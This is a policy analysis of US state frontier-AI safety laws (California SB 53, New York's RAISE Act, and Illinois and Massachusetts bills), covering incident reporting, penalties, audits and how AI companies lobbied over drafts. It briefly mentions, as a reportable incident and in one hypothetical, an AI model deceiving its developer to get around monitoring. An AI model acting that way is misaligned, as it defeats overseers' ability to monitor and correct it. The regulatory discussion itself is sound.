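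The laws define "critical safety incident" narrowly. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a developer's loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Under this definition, a company would not have to report the theft of its best model if nobody had yet been harmed. Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no harm. It counts when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A company that already tells the authorities about every serious theft or loss of control is therefore doing more than the laws require.

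### What developers have to do

A large developer's safety framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

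The leading companies already did much of this. In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication" of such frameworks as best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. New York's act repeats the finding almost word for word. A developer can meet the duty to report on a new model by publishing a system card, as Anthropic did before the law existed.

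That finding covers only published frameworks, and an adviser should check SB 53's other duties separately. One concerns models that a company uses only internally, perhaps to write code or run experiments. No public report is due for such a model because the company never releases it. But large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing, whereas in New York the state office has to agree to the schedule.

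SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports and send monthly updates to the person who made one. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Illinois adopted similar protections without that rule on proof, and the New York act adds none.

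The deadlines for reporting incidents also differ in when they start. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72 hours run from when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and New York has a similar rule. Suppose engineers find logs on a Monday strongly suggesting that a model deceived its overseers, and confirm it ten days later. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due by Thursday. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on confirming it, so the report would be due 25 days after that Monday. From January 2027, a developer operating in all three states will in practice have to prepare for the shorter deadline.

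### Who sets the standard

All three laws let the developer set its own safety standard. They require it to describe its approach to each topic and then follow that description, but none sets a minimum level of safety. The developer must describe its approach to using outside testers, for example, but on a plain reading it doesn't have to use them. New York's wording is slightly more demanding because developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic.

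Suppose a law requires AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. One developer's framework promises an outside test for biological risks before every release, while another's promises to consider such a test where appropriate. If both release a model without the test, the first has broken the law and may have to pay a penalty, while the second has probably complied, although the public faces the same danger from both. The law therefore gives a company's lawyers a reason to replace firm promises with vague ones.

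An adviser should therefore compare the framework a company publishes under the law with its earlier policies. A company can keep an ambitious voluntary policy on its website and publish a narrower document as its legal framework. The duty to follow the framework would then cover only the narrower document. The voluntary policy would still have some legal weight, because all three laws forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. But a statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time, which would probably cover a promise the company sincerely meant to keep when it made it.

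### Who checks

California depends mostly on what developers publish and what employees are willing to tell the state. A developer can black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must say what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Starting in 2028, Illinois will also require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to unredacted documents and any other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. However, the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's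 report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit is a large change for a company that has never let outsiders compare its conduct with its promises. The auditor has to check whether the company complies with the act and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of safety have real authority. But the act lets the developer decide what goes in its framework, so a company that perfectly carried out a weak plan could still pass.

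### What a breach costs

For a developer with a run rate (its current revenue projected over a full year) of $47 billion, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.002 percent of annual revenue, or 11 minutes' worth. The $3 million that New York and Illinois allow for later violations is about 34 minutes' worth. For a developer just above the $500 million cutoff, the California maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, or 17 hours' worth.

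These sums are small compared with what a company might gain by breaking a promise. Suppose an outside test would delay a new model by one week. The larger developer takes in about $900 million a week, so if the new model would raise that by only 1 percent, the delay would cost $9 million. That is nine times the California maximum, and the state might never find out about the violation. New York's original act allowed a $30 million penalty for repeat violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. That would have outweighed the $9 million only if the company thought it had more than a 30 percent chance of paying the full amount.

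The total could be higher, because the limits apply to each violation and none of the laws defines how to count them. If a developer promised to run a test on every model and skipped it for six models, a court might find one violation or six. Under New York's rule, the fines for six violations would total at most $16 million, or 0.03 percent of the larger company's revenue.

A lawsuit could also drive away customers, however. The attorney general would be publicly accusing the company of breaking its own safety rules, and a hospital or bank that was about to buy its services might reconsider. For a company that sells to such customers, the threat of losing them may be a stronger deterrent than the fine. But that threat depends on the attorney general suing, since only that office can seek the main penalties in any of the three states. New York and Illinois also state explicitly that their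 acts create no right for private citizens to sue over violations.

### Whether a regulator can stop a model or update the rules

None of the three laws lets a regulator block a model because it is unsafe. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the administrative costs. This is closer to registration than to licensing, because the statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any fees owed.

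The laws differ more in who can update the rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the legislature has to make any change. Illinois likewise asks its emergency management agency for recommendations. New York created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting and publication requirements. Pozza and colleagues list this authority among the act's main features, and it is close to the updating power Anthropic requested when it endorsed SB 53.

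New York's office could, for example, require developers to send it their frameworks directly or to publish more about an incident afterwards. The act's text gives much less support for a rule that would set a safety standard or require a particular test. Still, New York might later add to the duties that were in the act when it passed, so supporting the act is riskier for a company than supporting California's.

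### What to look for since January 2026

SB 53 has applied since the start of 2026, but it keeps much of the evidence about its effects confidential. Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly reports with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. New York's first report is due a year later and Illinois's by January 2029. During SB 53's first year, outsiders therefore have to rely mainly on the frameworks, the reports on new models and any lawsuit by the attorney general.

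A framework published in January 2026 shows that the developer responded to the law, but not that it changed its conduct. To measure change, a researcher would need to compare the framework with the company's earlier policies and look for promises that were added, dropped or made vaguer. The strongest evidence would come from a developer that had no framework in September 2025 and published a detailed one four months later. Even then, customers or European rules might be partly responsible. If a company merely retitled an old policy, the law has changed the consequences of breaking it but may not have changed how the company tests its models.

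A low number of reported incidents would also be hard to interpret. Developers might have become more careful, they might be failing to report incidents, or few events might meet the narrow definition. Comparing the reports with incidents that became public in other ways would help show which explanation is right.

A law's effects also depend on decisions state officials make after it passes. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. Some of those choices concern how much the law demands. For instance, the attorney general will have to decide how vague a framework can be before it no longer counts as describing the developer's approach. A strict answer would make SB 53 more demanding than its text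 suggests, without a new vote by the legislature.

### Whether writing existing practice into law matters

The case that these laws add little is straightforward. The California legislature itself found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks, it let them choose their own standards, and the fines are trivial to the largest of them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three laws. Such wide agreement may mean that the idea is sound, or that the requirement is too light for the companies to bother resisting.

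Supporters reply that a law makes voluntary promises enforceable. SB 53 does this by making a large developer liable to a penalty if it fails to comply with its own framework. The effect depends on how specific the promise is and how likely somebody is to notice a breach. A promise to test every model before release becomes considerably more reliable when employees can safely report a skipped test. A promise to take appropriate measures becomes almost no more reliable, because nobody could prove that the company had broken it.

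They also argue that the law stops companies from backsliding, but the text supports only the weaker claim that it makes backsliding visible. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. As the act is worded, a company could drop a test from its framework on Monday, release a model without the test on Tuesday and explain the change up to 30 days after making it. It could not drop the framework altogether or keep the change secret. This visibility helps if customers, journalists or legislators are willing to act on what they see.

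The best argument for codifying existing practice is that it would bind the developers that have not adopted it. Suppose three of five large developers already cover all ten of the law's topics in their frameworks, and the other two cover four each. The law adds nothing to what the first three publish, but the other two have to address 12 more topics between them. They may do so in a few thin paragraphs, so the real improvement could be smaller than that number suggests. The law may still be worth passing for its effect on those two.

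An adviser should therefore estimate separately how much the bill would change for the company that supports it and for everyone else it covers. If the bill changes little for the supporter but a lot for its rivals, the company may support it to raise their costs or to level the playing field. If it changes little for anyone, neither motive explains the support.

Small changes can also add up. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, says the three laws appear to be deliberately coordinated, with California requiring transparency, New York adding incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois adding the audit. The texts overlap more than this division suggests, since California already required incident reports and Illinois repeated most of the earlier duties. But Dunne's description fits what each law added to the ones before it. For a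 large developer already preparing to comply in California and New York, the only new duties in the Illinois act were the audit, a yearly disclosure statement and a requirement to publish machine-readable risk summaries. A company that supported the Illinois bill deserves credit for accepting the audit, but very little for accepting a duty to publish a framework, which California already required.

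## Tracing what the company changed in the text

A law that changes little for a company may have required much more in earlier drafts. To find out, an adviser can compare the drafts, in date order, with the company's letters, noting what legislators removed or added and whether the company endorsed the bill before or after those changes.

The order of endorsements and amendments matters because an endorsement covers only the bill's text at the time. Suppose a company endorses a bill that requires an audit, and legislators later delete that requirement. If the company protests, that is some evidence that it wanted the audit, but if it stays silent, it may have been glad to see the requirement go. A company that endorses the bill only after the deletion has not supported an audit.

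California's two frontier AI bills are good cases for tracing what a company changed, because Anthropic's letters on the first are public and legislative staff listed the amendments to the second.

### Anthropic's requests on SB 1047

The July 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write a safety framework, which the bill called a safety and security protocol, with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. Developers also had to consider guidance from a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The state could sue a developer for large penalties over an inadequate framework even if its model had harmed nobody.

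On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support this version but would support the bill if legislators made all of its amendments. Among other things, it asked them to:

- let companies decide what their frameworks contain, and allow lawsuits before any harm only over a missing or ignored framework, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophe;
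- make the quality of the framework a factor in deciding whether a company is liable after a catastrophe;
- abolish the Frontier Model Division;
- drop a rule on uniform pricing and a duty on cloud providers to collect information about their customers;
- allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents;
- remove the whistleblower rules that covered contractors.

Some of the reasons drew on experience that few legislators could have had. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing their Responsible Scaling Policy, but applying it to a product launch for the first time still exposed many ambiguities. A state agency writing standards for the whole industry could expect similar trouble.

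The legislature made some of the changes Anthropic had requested. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill seemed to be halfway between the original and its own proposal. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and left the state with much less power to act before harm occurred. But they gave some of the division's powers to California's Government Operations Agency, which could set binding requirements for auditors. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation before it caused harm. Legislators did not address Anthropic's complaints about cloud providers, reporting deadlines and whistleblowers. An adviser who searched the new draft only for the division's name would have missed the transfer of powers to the agency, so it is safer to trace what happened to each power.

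Evidence of a company's influence is seldom this clear. Anthropic made its requests in writing, matching amendments followed within weeks, and Senator Wiener said he believed he had addressed the company's core concerns (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Anthropic then stopped short of endorsing the bill, writing that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain.

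OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, as did some politicians with no AI company to protect. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but objected that the bill's structure still had substantial problems.

Even after the amendments, SB 1047 would have placed heavy duties on developers. According to a later staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors and keep any model that posed an unreasonable risk off the market. If a model caused harm or an imminent danger to the public, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30 percent for a repeat offence. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million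 for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He complained that it singled out the largest models and ignored whether a developer or customer was using them in high-risk settings, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. His stated objections did not concern audits or the size of the penalties, and he called for "severe consequences for bad actors".

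### An audit that lasted less than two months

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Its June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation of models. An adviser can compare the new bill, SB 53, with these recommendations, which came from neither the companies nor the bill's sponsor. Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar will join it as chief global affairs officer. This isn't evidence that he favoured the company in 2025, but it is relevant to anyone who cites the report as independent.

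The draft of SB 53 dated 8 July 2025 did not require audits. On 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added them, citing the working group. Starting in 2030, an outside auditor would check every year whether each large developer was following its own framework. The committee chose the late date to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee acted despite renewed objections from technology companies.

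Six weeks later, Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the industry, as Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the draft of 2 September, no longer mentions audits. A second analysis by the California Legislature, of the draft of 5 September, lists their removal among the recent amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The main changes between July and September were:

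| Provision | After the committee's July amendments | Draft of 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Frontier developers below that revenue | No duty to publish or report | Short public report on each model; incident reports |
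| Theft of a model's weights | Report every theft | Report only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Publish them | Send confidential summaries to the state |
| Changing who counts as a large developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and outside contractors working on catastrophic risk | Employees only |

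Most of these changes weakened the bill, but two strengthened it. The 8 July draft counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed or seriously injured more than 100 people, and by September the figure was 50. The September draft also restored some duties for smaller developers. The 8 July draft had covered them in full, but the committee then exempted them by adding the $100 million threshold. Under the September draft, a developer with revenue of $50 million, previously exempt, had to produce a short report. A developer with revenue of $300 million had to produce the same short report instead of meeting the full set of duties.

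The amendments also brought the bill closer to the working group's advice in some ways and further from it in others. The group had emphasized independent evaluation, so deleting the audit moved the bill away from its advice. It had also warned against using company size to decide whom to regulate, since small firms can build dangerous models. Covering the smaller developers therefore brought the bill closer to that advice, but raising the revenue threshold did the opposite.

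An adviser has to check such details in the drafts, because press reports can lag behind them. On 10 September, *Anthropic Backs SB 53* (Ticong, 2025) still gave the maximum penalty as $10 million, five days after legislators had cut it. Staff analyses can also mislead, as when the $500 million threshold is listed among the "recent amendments" to the draft of 5 September, although it was already in the draft of 2 September.

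### The date of the endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. Both houses had passed the bill by 13 September, according to PRIA's bill tracker, *California SB 53*. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it no longer required an audit, and the maximum penalty was $1 million. The endorsement therefore shows that Anthropic accepted a light statute, but it isn't evidence that the company would have accepted an audit or a $10 million fine.

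It is also not evidence that Anthropic had asked for the cuts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and Anthropic was not among the registered opponents, which were trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that one late change, which reduced the detail in some disclosures, came partly at the technology industry's request.

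Several features of the enacted SB 53 resemble what Anthropic proposed for SB 1047 in its 2024 letter. The law lets companies write their own standards, creates no new regulator, allows 15 days for ordinary incident reports and has developers keep unredacted copies of their documents for five years. These features were already in the draft of 8 July. The September amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and exempted lawful activity by the federal government, which also resembles requests in the letter. The resemblance makes Anthropic's influence plausible but does not prove it, since Wiener's staff could have reused ideas from the letter without any new lobbying, and other companies may have wanted the same things.

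SB 53 also omits what Anthropic had called the core of its proposal: liability after a catastrophe for a company whose framework fell short. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that with transparency alone, companies could declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval, and it considered harder incentives essential. SB 53 fines a company for breaking its own promises, but not for making weak ones. A year after the warning, Anthropic endorsed a bill that did not meet its earlier standard. It may have decided that a light law was the most it could get after a veto, or it may have come to prefer one.

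Anthropic's requests for later improvements weakly support the first explanation. It asked that developers disclose more detail about their tests and that regulators be able to update the rules. Legislators had just simplified the disclosures and taken away the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a large developer. In 2024 the company had wanted a state agency to be able only to raise the threshold, which would have covered fewer models, so the later request went further. A company that had lobbied for the legislators' two cuts would be unlikely to ask for their reversal three days later, unless it thought asking would do it no harm. Anthropic did not ask legislators to restore the audit or the higher penalty.

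The law has weaker enforcement than SB 1047, as Edwards (2025) wrote in *California's newly signed AI law*, and its critics treat the whole outcome as a victory for the industry. But the article's headline goes too far in claiming that the law gave the largest technology companies exactly what they wanted, because the trade groups were still asking for more. In a letter that the committee quotes, three of them called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

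### Repairing a defect or removing the bite

An industry request can improve a bill by fixing something unworkable, or it can remove the part that would have forced companies to change. To tell these apart, an adviser can identify the defect the company complained about, work out the smallest amendment that would fix it, and compare that with what the legislature did.

In 2024, Anthropic objected that SB 1047's whistleblower rules seemed to cover contractors of every kind, from data labellers to food vendors. That was a real defect, and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 fixed it by covering only firms whose services related to catastrophic risk. Legislators then removed contractors altogether, which went well beyond Anthropic's complaint. As the committee's staff pointed out, auditors and the outside specialists whom companies hire to attack their models in tests lost their protection.

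The rule on stolen models is similar. A duty to report every unauthorised access to a model's weights could flood the state with trivial reports, such as an engineer opening a file without permission. Legislators could have limited the duty to serious thefts. Instead they made it depend on death or bodily injury, which also excludes serious thefts that physically harm no one.

The audit requirement's obvious weakness was a shortage of qualified auditors. The committee had already dealt with that by delaying the requirement until 2030, so deleting it did nothing more to solve the problem. A respectable argument for deletion is that a poor audit can give false reassurance, and Anthropic had worried in 2024 that badly designed audits would miss the core safety questions, but that is a reason to write better rules for auditors. A committee member might also suspect that somebody had added the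 audit only to trade it away later. The committee's reliance on the working group makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The lower penalty doesn't match the complaint about paperwork errors either. Ticong describes a scale that ran from $10,000 for minor violations to $10 million for repeated and knowing breaches connected with catastrophic risk. Legislators lowered the maximum, but someone worried about paperwork should care about the bottom of the scale.

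By contrast, the longer reporting deadline looks mostly like a fix for a practical problem. Anthropic had argued that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people dealing with an incident. SB 53 gives companies 15 days but requires them to report imminent dangers within 24 hours, so the authorities still hear quickly about the incidents where speed matters most. They do lose some time on serious incidents that are not yet urgent.

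SB 1047's enforcement before harm is the most difficult case. Anthropic had good grounds for doubting that a new agency could write sound standards in 2024, but the power to sue over a bad framework would have forced a careless company to improve it. Here it helps to ask whether the company offered a substitute that would also burden it. Anthropic did, by proposing liability after a catastrophe. That liability is limited by what a company can pay, so one worth $5 billion that causes $50 billion of damage can cover at most a tenth of it. Still, accepting liability exposed the company to real losses. When SB 53 dropped liability as well, the public was left with neither the original enforcement nor the substitute. An adviser would notice this only by following the provision from one bill to the next.

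### New York's amendments after passage

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. According to the Californian committee's analysis, the bill as passed allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and required incident reports within 72 hours. It also protected employees and contractors who reported dangers, with a $10,000 fine for each violation of those protections.

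The amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated with the legislature cut both maximum penalties by 90 percent and left the act without whistleblower protections of its own. It also kept the 72-hour deadline and added an office that can write rules, so it did not weaken the law in every respect. A company that plans to cheat would welcome the lower fines but would have no reason to want a new office monitoring it.

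The maximum penalty for a first violation is now the same in California and New York. California's figure was probably a reference point in the New York negotiations, although comparing the texts can't prove it. If it was, whoever got the penalty cut in California also benefited in New York without having to ask for a cut there. An adviser in a third state should therefore trace a borrowed clause back to the bill where it first appeared, and look for the lobbying there.

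Readers cannot tell from the two versions of the RAISE Act who requested each change. Both houses had already passed the bill, so its sponsors were bargaining with a governor who could veto it. A sponsor in that position may accept an amendment without learning whether the idea came from the governor's lawyers or from a company that had spoken to them.

### What happens in private

The same uncertainty surrounds SB 53. At the hearing on 11 September, Wiener said he had worked intensively with "stakeholders including the administration" on the final amendments, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). A witness for one of the bill's sponsoring organisations gave a similar account, but neither specified who had wanted which change. Two months later, Wiener indicated in an interview that he could not recall key details of the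 last-minute changes, the San Francisco Public Press reported.

Companies can also keep their names off a request by working through trade associations. Gizmodo noted that Amazon, Google and Meta belonged to trade groups that opposed SB 53. An association's letter publicly commits its members to a position, but an outsider can't tell which member insisted on which paragraph or whether any disagreed. OpenAI wrote to Newsom about avoiding "duplication and inconsistencies" in regulation but did not mention SB 53, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. When the committee's vice-chair asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position, he said he couldn't speak for them.

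The threat of a veto hides influence even better. Suppose a company tells the governor's staff that a required audit would be expensive, and the staff tell the bill's sponsor that the governor has doubts about it. The sponsor deletes the requirement, and the public sees only the sponsor's amendment. But the governor might have had the same doubts without hearing from any company, and the published documents would be identical. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, so Wiener had reason to give way in either case.

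An adviser can recover some of this by asking the sponsor's staff, who may have kept dated lists of requested changes. The adviser can also ask the company whether it sought the removal of a provision, whether it objected when the provision was removed, and whether it would support restoring it. The adviser may be unable to verify the company's answers about past meetings, but can check a promise to support an audit requirement as soon as another legislature proposes one.

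## Comparing a company's positions on rival bills

In 2026, legislators in Illinois and Massachusetts proposed the kind of outside review that California had deleted from SB 53. They were also considering weaker proposals, so companies had to choose which to support. Those choices reveal more than Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 did, because a company that backs a demanding bill when a weaker one is available gives up a chance at lighter requirements.

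### What an endorsement costs

A letter of support costs a company almost nothing to write, but it may help pass a law that the company then has to obey. The expected cost of the endorsement is therefore what the law would cost the company, multiplied by how much the endorsement raises the law's chance of passing.

Suppose a strict law would cost a developer 100 and a light law would cost it 10, and that its endorsement would make either one 10 percentage points more likely to pass. Endorsing the strict law then has an expected cost of 10, and endorsing the light one has an expected cost of 1. If the praise for an endorsement is worth 5, a developer that cares only about money will endorse only the light law. A developer whose leaders value the strict law's safety benefits at 60 faces a net loss of 40 if it passes. Its expected loss from endorsing the strict law is therefore 4, which is less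 than the praise is worth, so it will endorse that law too. Because both developers would endorse the light law, only support for the strict one distinguishes them, which makes that support a costly signal.

Endorsing a strict bill can be much stronger evidence of a company's commitment to safety than endorsing a light one. Suppose an adviser starts out thinking a company is equally likely to be committed to safety or indifferent to it. If 90 percent of committed companies and 80 percent of indifferent ones would endorse a light bill, an endorsement raises the probability of commitment from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If 60 percent of committed companies and 10 percent of indifferent ones would endorse a strict bill, an endorsement raises it from 50 percent to 86 percent.

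The signal fails when the endorsement can't affect the outcome. A company can praise a strict bill that has no chance of passing, or one that is certain to pass, and collect the 5 without risk. The signal also fails when the law would cost the company little because it already does what the law requires. An adviser therefore has to ask what the rival bills were, how likely each was to pass when the company took its position, and what each would have cost that company.

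### Illinois: a liability shield

OpenAI backed Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced on 4 February 2026 (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, 2026). The bill would shield a frontier developer from liability if its model caused the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or more than $1 billion in property damage (Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, 2026). The protection would cover harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety plan and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

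The shield would therefore have protected a company that was careless but not reckless. Suppose a developer negligently skips a test and its model helps someone cause $3 billion of damage. Under SB 3444, the developer would owe the victims nothing if it had published its plan. If the damage were $900 million, the shield would not apply and the victims could sue as usual.

Two law professors criticised the bill to Munis. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law on highly dangerous activities typically disregards the company's state of mind, and that it would be very hard to prove a developer had acted intentionally. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills that would increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it gave developers near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement. OpenAI said it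 supported the bill because it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. But the bill had no means of enforcing the safety plan, so any reduction in risk would have depended mostly on the developers' own choices.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444 in April. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The company instead backed SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish a safety and child protection plan and set up a system for reporting incidents. The bill would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death.

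SB 3444's shield would have protected Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so opposing it is potentially a costly signal. But the experts Munis consulted thought the bill was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic was giving up little. If the shield was worth $50 million a year to Anthropic, and its opposition cut the bill's chances from 5 percent to 3, the company gave up an expected $1 million a year and got favourable publicity in return. Its support for SB 3261 may also have been self-interested. Liability for harm to children costs developers with many young users the most, so a company that sells mainly to businesses could support it at little cost.

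OpenAI's position is more informative than Anthropic's in one respect. A company loses goodwill by backing an unpopular bill, and OpenAI could have stayed silent. It accepted the criticism instead, which suggests that it highly valued the shield, establishing the idea for other states to copy, or its relations with the sponsor.

### Illinois: the audit both companies accepted

A month later, both companies supported Illinois Senate Bill 315, which required yearly third-party audits. Legislators announced their plans for the bill on 13 May. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that they were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. The House passed the bill two weeks later, according to *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits* (Perlo, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson praised the legislature's "bipartisan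 leadership" and "thoughtful framework".

The last reported committee deadline for SB 3444 was 24 April, so its liability shield may no longer have been available when OpenAI spoke up for SB 315. OpenAI's support for SB 315 therefore may not mean that it chose an audit over a shield. The blog Anintent argues that the two positions are consistent, since an audit is an expense and liability for a catastrophe could destroy a company. This is plausible, as a $10 million audit would cost a developer with a run rate of $47 billion about 0.02 percent of its annual revenue.

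OpenAI's support for SB 315 counts against the simplest version of the liability explanation, in which the company supports regulation only in return for a liability shield, because SB 315 offered no shield. Legislators added an amendment stating that the bill gives private citizens no new right to sue, but the amendment did not take away their existing rights. The hope of a single national standard better explains OpenAI's support, and it also fits what the company did next in Massachusetts.

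Anthropic claims to have been the first AI laboratory to support SB 315, according to Anintent. Legislators also amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how auditors would protect confidential information. These changes look like improvements to the bill, because developers must still pass an audit. Legislators also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028, which gave auditors more time to prepare but let companies go another year without audits.

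State representative Daniel Didech said legislators had been comfortable keeping the audit requirement in the bill because small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the audits. A shortage of auditors is therefore a weaker excuse for any company that opposes an audit now, though it was the obvious weakness of the audit requirement that California deleted.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed SB 315, so we can't tell from the bill which of them is more committed to safety. Chamber of Progress, a trade group, opposed it, as it had opposed SB 53. When a trade group fights a bill that individual companies have endorsed, an adviser should ask whether any of those companies are members and, if so, whether they have told the group to stop.

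### Massachusetts: audits or evaluations

In Massachusetts the companies disagreed while the result was still open. The state Senate considered AI safety as part of a large economic development bill. The committee's version required large developers to have safety frameworks and left a commission to consider whether to require audits, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. The Senate passed a considerably stricter version on 23 July 2026. The terms described in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) match an amendment that Senator Rush offered that day, *Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026).

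The amendment would require a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois, but starting in January 2027. It would also add two duties that no other state has imposed. Every 180 days, a large developer would have to publish a report on the catastrophic risks of its models, including any internal model materially more capable than those it has released. The report would have to contain enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. An outside evaluator would have to assess the models themselves at least every 120 days.

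An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed its own plan. A Massachusetts evaluator would independently judge how dangerous the models are, how well the safeguards work, and whether the models can automate AI research. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and would have to state whether it disagreed with the developer's risk report. It would also publish its own findings, with limited redactions, whereas in Illinois the developer publishes the auditor's report. A developer could therefore pass the Illinois audit by following a weak plan and still receive a highly critical evaluation in Massachusetts.

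Even so, the proposal is still a light law. It sets no safety standard, and Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. A company's support for it is not evidence that the company would accept a regulator that could block a model.

Anthropic called Massachusetts's proposal to require independent evaluations of AI models "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to the conference committee and to Senator Barry Finegold on 18 and 19 August, asking Massachusetts to copy Illinois. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, citing an article in The Information, reports that Google also opposed the evaluations and that safety groups supported them.

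OpenAI preferred the Illinois model, even though it was not the weakest version on offer. That model includes a yearly audit, which the Senate committee had been willing to leave to a commission. But OpenAI was already going to face that audit in Illinois from 2028, so a matching law in Massachusetts would have added very little to its obligations. Its preference shows that it would accept the same duty in a second state.

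### OpenAI's objections and the patchwork

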